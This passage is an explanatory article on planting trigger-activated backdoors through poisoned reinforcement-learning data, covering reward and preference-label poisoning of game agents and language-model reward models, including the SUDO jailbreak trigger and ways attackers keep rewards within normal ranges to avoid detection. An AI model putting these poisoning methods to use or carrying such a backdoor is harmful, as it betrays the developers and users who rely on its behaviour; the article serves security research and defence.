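# Planting backdoors in language models through poisoned reinforcement-learning data

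## What a backdoor is, and which data reinforcement learning lets an outsider write

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behavior that an attacker introduces through training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a visual pattern or a situation. Without it, the model behaves as its developer expects, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. In an early demonstration from image recognition, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) built a classifier for US street signs that identified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a certain sticker on them. Its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%.

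Language models are open to the same attack because their developers do not write all of the training data. After training a model on general text, developers put it through further stages, called post-training, that turn it into a usable assistant. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the example answers and human judgments for these stages often come from third parties, and that developers cannot always verify them. Some of the stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce outputs that scored well. An outsider who writes part of the data for such a stage can try to plant a backdoor, but has less direct control than someone who writes examples for the model to imitate.

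### Four conditions

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker takes a fraction of the training examples, puts a short fixed phrase before the question, and changes the target answer to agree with the user. The finished model still corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees with the user when the phrase comes before the question.

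A behavior of this kind is a backdoor if it meets four conditions:

1. It depends on a trigger.
2. An attacker chose it.
3. The model is otherwise normal, in ability and in safety.
4. Training caused it, so that a model without the poisoned examples does not react to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues built the condition about training into their formal definition, which compares the attacker's model with an honestly trained one. The attacker's model must give a different output from the honest one on every input that contains the trigger. It must still reach the accuracy that the user demands on the user's held-out test data.

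Experimenters can check whether poisoned data created a backdoor by trying the trigger on a model that never saw that data. If the trigger makes that model more harmful too, it is just an effective prompt, not a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, added their trigger word to prompts for a model trained without poisoned data, and its answers became no more harmful. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. With the trigger present, the original model gave harmful output 13.9% of the time. The figure was 15.6% after training on clean math problems, and 67.1% after training on the same problems plus 200 poisoned ones.

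### Neighboring problems that are not backdoors

Backdoor poisoning is one kind of data poisoning, which covers any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates it from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse on everything, and from targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a few particular inputs. An availability attack shows up in routine performance tests, but a backdoor attack doesn't affect those results and works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

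A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions by exploiting a weakness the model already has, so it doesn't require tampering with the training data. Rando and Tramèr, and also Guo and colleagues, use the confusing term "jailbreak backdoors" for backdoors that switch off refusals. To the person typing the prompt, the result looks much the same as a jailbreak, but it has a different cause, and a developer would have to look for that cause in a different place.

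Reward hacking, which is closer to the subject, occurs when a model in reinforcement learning arrives at outputs that score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, it may pad an answer because longer answers score higher, or pass a test without solving the problem. A poisoned reward works through the same mechanism, since training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. In ordinary reward hacking, however, no attacker chose the behavior, and it usually isn't limited to inputs with a secret trigger.

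Reinforcement learning can also openly retrain a model to be harmful, and *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case. It trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful requests, with no answers attached. The models wrote the answers, another language model rated how harmful each one was, and reinforcement learning made the highest-rated kind more likely. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the share of fully harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.58% to 99.04%. Even ten training requests brought the average over two test sets to 89%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on three ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 78.28% to 80.93%, although its successor Llama-3.1 lost almost six points.

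This experiment does not plant a backdoor, because the retrained model has no trigger. It complies with harmful requests from everybody, so a developer who tried one would probably notice. Liu and colleagues also assume an attacker who runs the whole training process and writes the scoring rule, not an outsider. NIST has a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for removing a model's safety behavior in this way. The experiment is still relevant to backdoors because it shows how little data reinforcement learning needs once the reward favors harmful answers. The difficulty for an outsider is making somebody else's reward favor them only when the trigger is present.

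### How the training stages work

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers collect prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjust the model to minimize

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Minimizing this quantity makes the given answers $y$ more probable, so the model learns to imitate whatever they contain.

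Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the model answer with a comparison. For a given prompt, a person sees two completions and marks the better one. Trainers use many such pairs to fit a second network, the reward model $r$, which assigns a single number to any prompt and completion. If $y^+$ is the chosen completion and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

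If the reward model scores the chosen completion one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen completion one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The formula treats whichever completion is labeled chosen as the better one, so an annotator who swaps the labels turns the small loss into the large one, and the reward model learns the reverse preference. Rando and Tramèr swapped labels in this way to plant a trigger word that elicits harmful answers in general.

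Next, the language model writes completions to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model. In early RLHF this was mostly proximal policy optimization (PPO). It looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

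The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Trainers want this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy optimized only for the reward model's score can end up producing useless text that scores well.

The penalty also makes it harder for an attacker to train in a behavior that the SFT model almost never shows, though the effect can be small. When Liu and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the penalty, 96.86% of answers were fully harmful. The share was 94.07% with the penalty in the loss and 87.21% with the penalty subtracted from the reward. Their reward favored harm on every training prompt, which is more than an outsider can usually arrange, so this is a bad case for the defender.

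Preference labels are not the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a reference or run unit tests. Training on such a verifiable reward goes by the abbreviation RLVR, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes a gradual shift of practice from preference-based RLHF toward it. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO trains an extra network to estimate how well a completion ought to have scored. GRPO does without that network: it samples several completions of the same prompt and compares each one with the others. The advantage of completion $i$, which sets how strongly training pushes toward it or away from it, is

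$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five completions of one math problem, three of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.6. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. Each correct completion gets an advantage of 0.4/0.49 = 0.82 and each wrong one −0.6/0.49 = −1.22. Training makes the correct completions more probable and the wrong ones less. (The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. With $G-1$ in the denominator they would be 0.73 and −1.10.)

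If only one of the five completions is correct, the mean falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.4, so the success gets an advantage of 2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal. Some trainers discard groups in which the completions are all wrong or all correct. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does this and also omits the KL penalty. An attacker can therefore use reinforcement to amplify a behavior that appears occasionally, but not one that never appears in a group.

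### Who writes the output

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an attacker who poisons the data writes the outputs that the model will imitate. The central difference in most reinforcement learning is that the model writes its own outputs, so the attacker can only influence which of them the reward favors.

*DeepSeekMath* makes the difference precise by writing each method's update in the same form, as a step that changes the probability of an output, multiplied by a weight. In SFT, the outputs come from the dataset and the weight is always 1. In PPO and GRPO, the outputs come from the current policy and the weight depends on the reward. This weight can be negative, in which case training lowers the output's probability.

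For this reason, Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised training. Their attacker chooses some prompts and labels completions while the developer collects data for the reward model. Once PPO begins, the policy writes new completions and the reward model scores them, and the attacker takes no part in either step. A poisoned label therefore has to change the reward model's scores, and those scores then have to change the policy.

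So the attacker depends on what the model already does some of the time. Safety training does not eliminate harmful answers. Guo and colleagues found that drawing many samples brings out harmful completions that a single sample seldom shows. A corrupted reward can amplify these completions, so the attacker no longer needs to write harmful text. When Liu and colleagues compared their retraining with a supervised version, they had to obtain 64 harmful answers for the supervised version from a model without safety training. It reached 89.23% on AdvBench with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about ten points lower than reinforcement learning.

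The boundary between the two kinds of training is less clear in real pipelines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in September 2026, describes how the developers of DeepSeek R1 sampled outputs from a model near the end of its reinforcement learning, filtered them, and used them in a supervised dataset of roughly 800,000 examples. An output rewarded in one stage can thus become an example to imitate in the next. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one final model. Outside data may enter at any of these stages.

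### What an outsider can control

Four kinds of access recur in the research. One is access to trajectories, also called rollouts, which are full records of what a policy did on a task. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt plus either its completion or a series of actions.

| What the outsider writes | Who could be in that position | What the outsider cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Someone who runs or tampers with the environment, sensor or grading service that returns the score | Choose the actions or completions that the policy produces |
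| Preference labels, often with the prompts | A paid annotator, a user whose feedback the developer collects, the supplier of a preference dataset | Write or score the completions that the policy produces during reinforcement learning |
| Prompts with reference answers | The publisher of a problem set that developers download | Write the completions, or change the program that checks them |
| Complete trajectories | A participant in training that runs on many parties' computers, a supplier of recorded episodes | Set the score, where the trainer does the grading, or control what honest contributors submit |

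Control over rewards is the most direct of these positions, apart from those that let an outsider write the policy's outputs. It suits games and control tasks, where an environment returns a score after each action. In RLHF, a learned reward model gives the score instead. That model is trained on preference labels, so an outsider who supplies some of them can influence the reward without direct access to the scoring system.

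This route depends on the developer reusing the reward model's prompts in the PPO stage, as Rando and Tramèr assume. If the developer used separate prompts, the trigger might never appear in the policy's training. The assumption matches one published pipeline from the AI company Anthropic, but it is hard to say how widely it holds. Lambert notes that the paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the early standard, does not document whether its stages shared prompts.

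An outsider who supplies prompts with reference answers faces a stricter constraint, because the checking program still rewards only correct answers. The attacker in the experiments by Guo and colleagues does not alter that program. The poisoned prompts have to make the unwanted behavior and the correct answer occur together, so that the unchanged program rewards both.

Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their study of poisoned preference data because they consider it robust to such poisoning when a single party runs the training. That is reasonable when the reward comes from an automatic check, since no preference labels are involved. But GRPO does not require an automatic check. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, and a developer could fit such a model to human preferences, in which case swapped labels would matter again. The argument also does not cover training that accepts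 completions from untrusted participants. Someone who submits complete trajectories writes the outputs, and so comes closest to the position of an attacker on supervised data.

### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behavior. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big],$$

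where $\mathcal{T}$ inserts the trigger into a test prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model at the end of training, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of behaviors that count as success. The number means little without its companion, clean performance, which is how the model behaves when no trigger is present. A model that complies with every harmful request would score close to 100% with any trigger one cared to add. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if it achieves a high success rate and also preserves performance on clean inputs. In Khilar's example a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00, while the model goes on answering about 88% of untriggered questions correctly.

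Clean performance covers both ability and safety, but papers label these differently. Khilar uses "clean accuracy" to mean correct answers to untriggered questions. Guo and colleagues use it to mean a safety score on untriggered prompts, and they report ability separately.

A poisoned model should be compared with one that went through the same training without the poison. In the math experiments by Guo and colleagues, the safety score of Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after training on clean problems alone, and to 22.1 when the training data included poisoned problems. Ordinary training therefore accounts for 5 of the 5.5 points that a comparison with the original model would attribute to the poison.

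Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers measure success differently. Sanderson and colleagues inspected answers by hand and counted those that complied harmfully. Liu and colleagues used a language model as a judge and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness rating. Rando and Tramèr compared scores from a reward model trained on unpoisoned data, and deleted the trigger from each prompt before scoring so that it could not affect the score.

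## Poisoned rewards and backdoors in game-playing and control agents

Researchers first planted backdoors through reinforcement learning in agents, which are policies that play games or control vehicles and robots. An agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state $s$ (in a video game, the last few frames on the screen) and takes an action $a$, such as moving left. It then receives a reward $r$, and the next state $s'$ appears. Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less: if $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its size. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on. An action is therefore worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

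$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s').$$

The advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, or how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state.

Most attacks on agents are designed to make the agent take one action chosen by the attacker, called the target action, whenever the trigger appears in the state, even where that action is disastrous. The agent should still earn its usual return when the trigger is absent, and this return measures its clean performance.

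### Fixed rewards: TrojDRL and BadRL

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) presented the first attack of this kind, on agents learning six Atari games. The attack put a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of a small share of the game frames. At those steps, it also replaced the game's reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. Later papers write these two rewards as $+c$ and $-c$.

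The attack needs both the reward for the target action and the penalty for other actions. If every action earned +1 when the patch was present, training would raise the value of the state, and no action would have an advantage over the others. The penalty keeps that value down, so the target action has an advantage.

Kiourti and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker, both of which can change frames and rewards. The strong attacker, such as a company that a developer pays to do the training, can also override the agent's choices, and it forced the target action at half of the poisoned steps. The weak attacker, which supplies a tampered environment, can't override choices, so it has to wait for the agent to choose the target action. This doesn't take long in Breakout because the game has only four actions.

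Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make the agents take the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. With the patch on the screen, a Breakout agent poisoned by the weak attacker lost a life after 26 states on average, while a normally trained agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the two agents lasted about equally long (621 and 613 states). Smaller patches required more poisoning.

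Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), reduced the amount of poison by choosing the moments for it. In Breakout, a wrong move at the very start of the game costs little, so they considered poison wasted there. They defined the attack value of a state as the return that an agent would lose by taking the target action $a^\dagger$ instead of the best one,

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a^\dagger),$$

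and poisoned only the states with the highest attack values. ($\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $Q^*$ gives the worth of each action under it.) They also optimized the trigger, so that learning it would interfere as little as possible with learning the game. Instead of a reward of 1, they used the smallest positive reward that the game itself gives.

BadRL poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, roughly a tenth of the rate in TrojDRL. Its attack success rate was 100% in all four games. At the same poisoning rates, TrojDRL reached 99.4% in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three. Without the trigger, the BadRL agents kept at least 93.9% of normal performance.

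To achieve its low poisoning rate, BadRL needs more access. The attacker must have a simulator of the victim's task to estimate $Q^*$, and in the headline results the attacker can also override the agent's actions. Cui and colleagues also counted success only in the states with a high attack value where they chose to show the trigger. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested BadRL more strictly by putting the trigger into every state of an episode, but gave it a hand-made trigger instead of an optimized one. BadRL's success rate was 99.3% in Breakout, 47.2% in Q\*bert and 0.2% in Highway Merge, a simple driving task. It hardly poisoned anything in Highway Merge because so few states there have a high attack value.

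Optimized triggers still work well when the attacker has the resources to optimize them. *TooBadRL* (2025), which optimizes both the trigger and the timing of the poisoning, reports attack success rates of up to 99.9% on a classic control task and up to 98.3% on a simulated hopping robot, with little loss of performance when the trigger is absent.

### Why a fixed reward can fail

Results on Atari games made the attack look more general than it is. In some tasks, the rewards an agent can earn later outweigh a fixed poisoned reward.

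Suppose that $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In a triggered state, the target action leads to a state worth 0 and another action leads to a state worth 10. The returns are

$$Q(\text{target}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1, \qquad Q(\text{other}) = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.$$

An agent that maximizes its return will ignore the trigger and accept the penalty. Any $c$ above 4.5 would make following the trigger the better choice here, but a $c$ of 5 would be too small if the second state were worth 20. The attacker would have to know in advance how much return depends on the agent's action in every state of the task.

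Rathbun and colleagues proved that no choice of $c$ solves this for every task. For any fixed $c$ and any poisoning rate $\beta$ below 1, they constructed a task in which the target action is the worse choice whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. In another task they constructed, the backdoor works but worsens the agent's ordinary behavior. The agent can take a short route or a long one, and each extra step gives it another chance to meet the trigger and collect $+c$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $1-\beta$, the long route is better under the poisoned rewards, although the short route is best in the real task. These proofs show only that such tasks exist, and the second requires a rather extreme $\gamma$, above 0.995 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

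Still, both problems appeared in experiments. Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak version of TrojDRL with the largest $c$ that seemed safe for each task. The attack's success rate was only 57.2% in Highway Merge. In Car Racing it was 73.0%, but the agent's clean return fell to 26.6% of normal, which any developer would have noticed.

### Canceling future value: SleeperNets

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea's solution, SleeperNets, adapts the reward to what is at stake. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

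$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action and the first term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. The agent will later collect future rewards worth $\gamma V(s')$, and the second term subtracts exactly that amount in advance. Only the first term is left in the return.

In the example above, the target action now earns a reward of $1 - 0 = 1$ and has a return of 1. The other action earns $0 - 9 = -9$ and has a return of $-9 + 9 = 0$. The target action is better by 1, and the gap would be the same if the other state were worth 20 or 2,000.

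The attacker makes a second correction one step earlier. Without it, states that come just before a trigger would seem better or worse than they are, which is how the long route in the earlier example became attractive. If $\tilde{s}'$ is the triggered version of the next state $s'$, the reward for the step that leads to it becomes

$$r' = r - \gamma V(\tilde{s}') + \gamma V(s').$$

The step is then worth what it would have been worth had the trigger not appeared.

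It follows that the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there, so the policy can maximize that value only by always taking the target action. This guarantees that the attack succeeds. It also follows that every ordinary state has the same value in the poisoned task as in the original, so a policy that is best for the poisoned task is also best for the original. This guarantees stealth, in the sense that clean performance is unchanged.

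The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each corresponds to exactly one ordinary state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy. The proofs describe the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Rathbun and colleagues approximate the state values by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the rewards the agent received after each step. They then edit the record before the agent trains on it. An attacker would need access to the machine that stores these records.

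SleeperNets achieved a 100% success rate in all six tasks tested: Breakout, Q\*bert, Car Racing, Highway Merge, a simulated robot car and Bitcoin trading. Clean return was at least 96.5% of normal. The poisoning budgets ranged from 0.005% of steps in the trading task to 0.5% in the three driving tasks. Because the attacker could stop poisoning whenever the backdoor was working perfectly, the actual poisoning rate fell as low as 0.0006% in the trading task.

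In Car Racing with $c = 10$, the cancellation raised the success rate from 22.3% to 100%. In Highway Merge, however, SleeperNets reached 100% even without the cancellation, while TrojDRL reached 57.2% with the same $c$ and budget. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difference to SleeperNets editing episodes after they end, when the attacker can see how each one turned out.

### Bounded rewards: Q-Incept

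The rewards that SleeperNets plants can become arbitrarily large, a weakness its paper acknowledges. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) examined earlier attacks in Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, and found planted rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A developer could catch these by flagging any reward outside the normal range. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which would weaken the attack even if nobody was looking for one.

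If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, neither a fixed nor an adaptive reward can make the target action the better choice in the example. The attacker can at best give it a reward of 1 and the other action a reward of 0, which leaves the target action with a return of 1 and the other with 9. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either, because the agent then experiences how badly the action turns out.

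Q-Incept, the attack in this paper, changes the record of which action the agent took. The attacker finds steps in finished episodes where the agent chose a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded state, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The target action then appears to have produced the good result. In the example, the attacker takes a step that led to the state worth 10, relabels the action as the target action, and sets the reward to 1, keeping every reward within the normal range. The target action now appears to be worth $1 + 9 = 10$, while the other action is worth at most 9 if its reward is 0.

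The attacker also uses steps at which the agent did badly, keeping the recorded action but adding the trigger and assigning the lowest normal reward, so that ignoring the trigger appears to lead to low reward. To tell good steps from bad ones, the attacker trains a separate network on the agent's experience to estimate $Q$.

Rathbun and colleagues proved the same two guarantees as for SleeperNets, but with bounded rewards. The proofs again assume that triggers never occur naturally, and now also that the attacker knows the best action in every state. The team then compared the three attacks on seven tasks, keeping all planted rewards within the range the attacker had observed.

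| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

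Breakout, one of the games used to demonstrate TrojDRL, is the easiest task to poison. The player can often stand still safely for several steps, so a planted reward has little future value to outweigh. In Highway Merge, SleeperNets needed to poison only 0.5% of steps when its rewards were unlimited, but with bounded rewards, even Q-Incept at 10% succeeded in fewer than two thirds of cases. Rewards in this task are always positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode immediately.

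The attack's success depends mostly on the relabeled actions. When Rathbun and colleagues left them out and kept everything else, the success rate in CAGE-2 fell below 5%. But relabeling requires more access than changing rewards does. An attacker who can change the agent's recorded actions is in nearly the same position as someone who poisons supervised data.

### Attackers outside the training run

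The attackers described so far all have some access to the victim's training while it runs. Other researchers have asked what an attacker could do by publishing a dataset, an opponent or a simulator for the victim to download.

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) poisons datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded experience. The attacker first trains a separate agent on the same data to get the lowest possible return. This agent supplies a harmful action for each state, and the attacker adds records in which that action, together with the trigger, earns a high reward. Lowering the reward of good actions in triggered states would not be enough, because it teaches the agent to avoid those actions but not which bad action to take instead. Actions with low recorded rewards aren't necessarily bad either, because reasonably competent policies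 usually produced the recordings.

BAFFLE therefore falsifies rewards, but only in the published file. Gong and colleagues changed 10% of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task, then trained agents with nine algorithms, all of which were vulnerable. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, or about 5% of an episode, performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. These figures measure lost performance, not how often the agent took a particular action, so they aren't comparable with the success rates in the table. The 10% poisoning rate is also far higher than in most of the online attacks.

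The Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, described in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), exploits the common practice of training an agent against opponents that other people have published. The attacker supplies a malicious opponent and does not tamper with the victim's data or rewards. The opponent makes only legal moves and usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a particular sequence of moves, the trigger, and observes how the victim responds. If the victim happens to respond with the sequence the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. This raises the victim's reward, so training reinforces the victim's preceding actions. After giving away a set amount of reward, the opponent returns to normal play.

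The attacker first trains a strategy to lose quickly, even to an opponent playing its worst. A separate network infers the victim's moves from what the opponent can see. Once the victim is in use, anyone who knows the trigger can exploit it just by playing the right moves. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by 80%. The method depends on the victim trying the desired response by chance, which becomes less likely as the sequence gets longer.

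*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a simulator. Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, and the developer computes the rewards separately. The attacker can't see or change the rewards and doesn't know the developer's intended task.

Their attack, Daze, relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task. Occasionally the simulator adds the trigger to the state. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again, so the agent loses nothing by taking it. If the agent does something else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions. These usually go badly, so the developer's reward function correctly assigns low rewards. Over time the agent learns to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger.

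Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the untampered one. The main assumption is that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. They argue that the result should usually hold even if this assumption fails in a few states, since an agent acting randomly will soon reach a state where its choice of action matters.

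In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, Daze achieved success rates between 97.6% and 99.9%. In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1% of steps, it achieved 92.4% to 98.5%. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets for continuous movements reached at most 65.5% and 7.5%, respectively, on the same robot tasks, even though they could read and change the rewards. The comparison is not entirely fair to these older attacks, because they were originally designed for agents that choose from a short list of separate actions.

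The researchers then moved two poisoned policies from simulation to real robots. When the trigger was present, a wheeled robot accelerated and crashed into another vehicle at an intersection it normally crossed safely, and a robot waiter turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. The success rates for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation. The physical runs show that the backdoor can survive the move to a real robot, but they don't measure how often it does. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a practical obstacle for attackers, who can change what a real robot's camera sees but not the other readings that the policy receives. Its attack uses printed triggers and outperformed earlier attacks on a small wheeled robot.

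Defenders have tried to find backdoors in the internal activations of such agents, as in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024). However, the attacks above developed mostly in response to limits on the attacker's access rather than to defenses.

### Which lessons apply to language models

None of these attacks targeted a language model, but some of their findings apply to rewards in general. For example, a poisoned reward has to distinguish the attacker's behavior from other responses to the same triggered input, as the +1 and −1 rewards did in TrojDRL. In GRPO, all completions in a group share the same prompt, including any trigger in it, so rewarding them equally would teach the model nothing.

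An accurate reward function offers limited protection. In Daze and the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, the reward is accurate, but the attacker arranges for the unwanted behavior to earn it. The poisoned math problems of Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model.

The problem that SleeperNets solves mostly disappears when a language model writes a single answer, because the reward comes once, at the end, and no later state has a value that could outweigh it. In the worked example, the term $0.9 \times 10$ would be missing and a fixed reward of ±1 would be enough. Very large rewards also stop being useful, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the attacker sets every reward in a group, +10 and −10 produce the same advantages as +1 and −1. Future value would matter again for a language model that works through a task in many steps and collects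 rewards along the way.

Giving a single reward for a whole completion also makes the attacker's signal less precise. In a game, the attacker can reward one action at one moment. A reward for a whole completion raises or lowers the probability of hundreds of tokens (word fragments) together, including those unrelated to the backdoor.

The number of possible actions is a greater obstacle. An agent in Breakout that chooses at random takes the target action a quarter of the time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible completions of 100 tokens, so an attacker can't wait for the model to produce a particular one. The target has to be a broad kind of answer, such as any answer that complies with a harmful request, and the reward has to detect it however it is worded.

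How often such answers appear depends on the starting policy. The agents in the online experiments learned their tasks during the poisoned training and tried almost every action early on. A language model, however, already has strong tendencies when reinforcement learning begins. If safety training has reduced its rate of harmful answers to one in 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight completions will contain one, and the attacker will have no harmful answer to reinforce in the other groups.

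Pretraining also helps the attacker, who doesn't have to teach the model how to write a harmful answer. This makes the poisoning rates from games a poor guide to how much poisoning a language model needs. Even the 0.025% poisoning rate in TrojDRL amounted to 20,000 poisoned states, while Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor with 200 poisoned problems.

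## Poisoned preference labels and the universal jailbreak trigger

Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that a dishonest annotator can plant a backdoor through the preference labels in RLHF. The model then complies with harmful requests on any topic when the prompt ends in a secret word. The two researchers call this a universal jailbreak backdoor and compare the trigger to sudo, the Unix command that grants administrator rights. Earlier attacks on language models had narrower aims, such as making a model produce negative output about one chosen name.

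### What the annotator does

Rando and Tramèr modeled the attack on the way Anthropic collected its harmlessness data in 2022. An annotator writes a prompt meant to provoke harmful behavior, reads two answers from a model without safety training, and marks the less harmful one. The attacker is an annotator who ends some prompts with the trigger and marks the more harmful answer instead. Harmful prompts don't expose the attacker, because developers collect them on purpose to teach the model how to respond.

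The attack then has to work in two stages. In the first, the reward model must learn to rank answers correctly without the trigger and the wrong way round with it:

$$r(x, y_{\text{safe}}) > r(x, y_{\text{harm}}), \qquad r(\mathcal{T}(x), y_{\text{harm}}) > r(\mathcal{T}(x), y_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger added. Honest and poisoned pairs teach opposite rankings, and only the trigger distinguishes them. The reward model can therefore fit both only by reversing its ranking when the trigger is present.

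In the second stage, PPO can transfer this reversal to the language model only if some of the prompts used in this stage contain the trigger, so the attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts.

### Reversing the reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Anthropic's published harmlessness data, which contains 42,537 comparisons, instead of hiring annotators. In a random share of these comparisons, they added the word SUDO to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then fine-tuned two of Meta's open models, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, with supervised learning and built the reward models from the fine-tuned versions.

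The table gives each reward model's accuracy on about 2,200 test pairs with the trigger added. A model is correct on a pair if it scores the harmless completion higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
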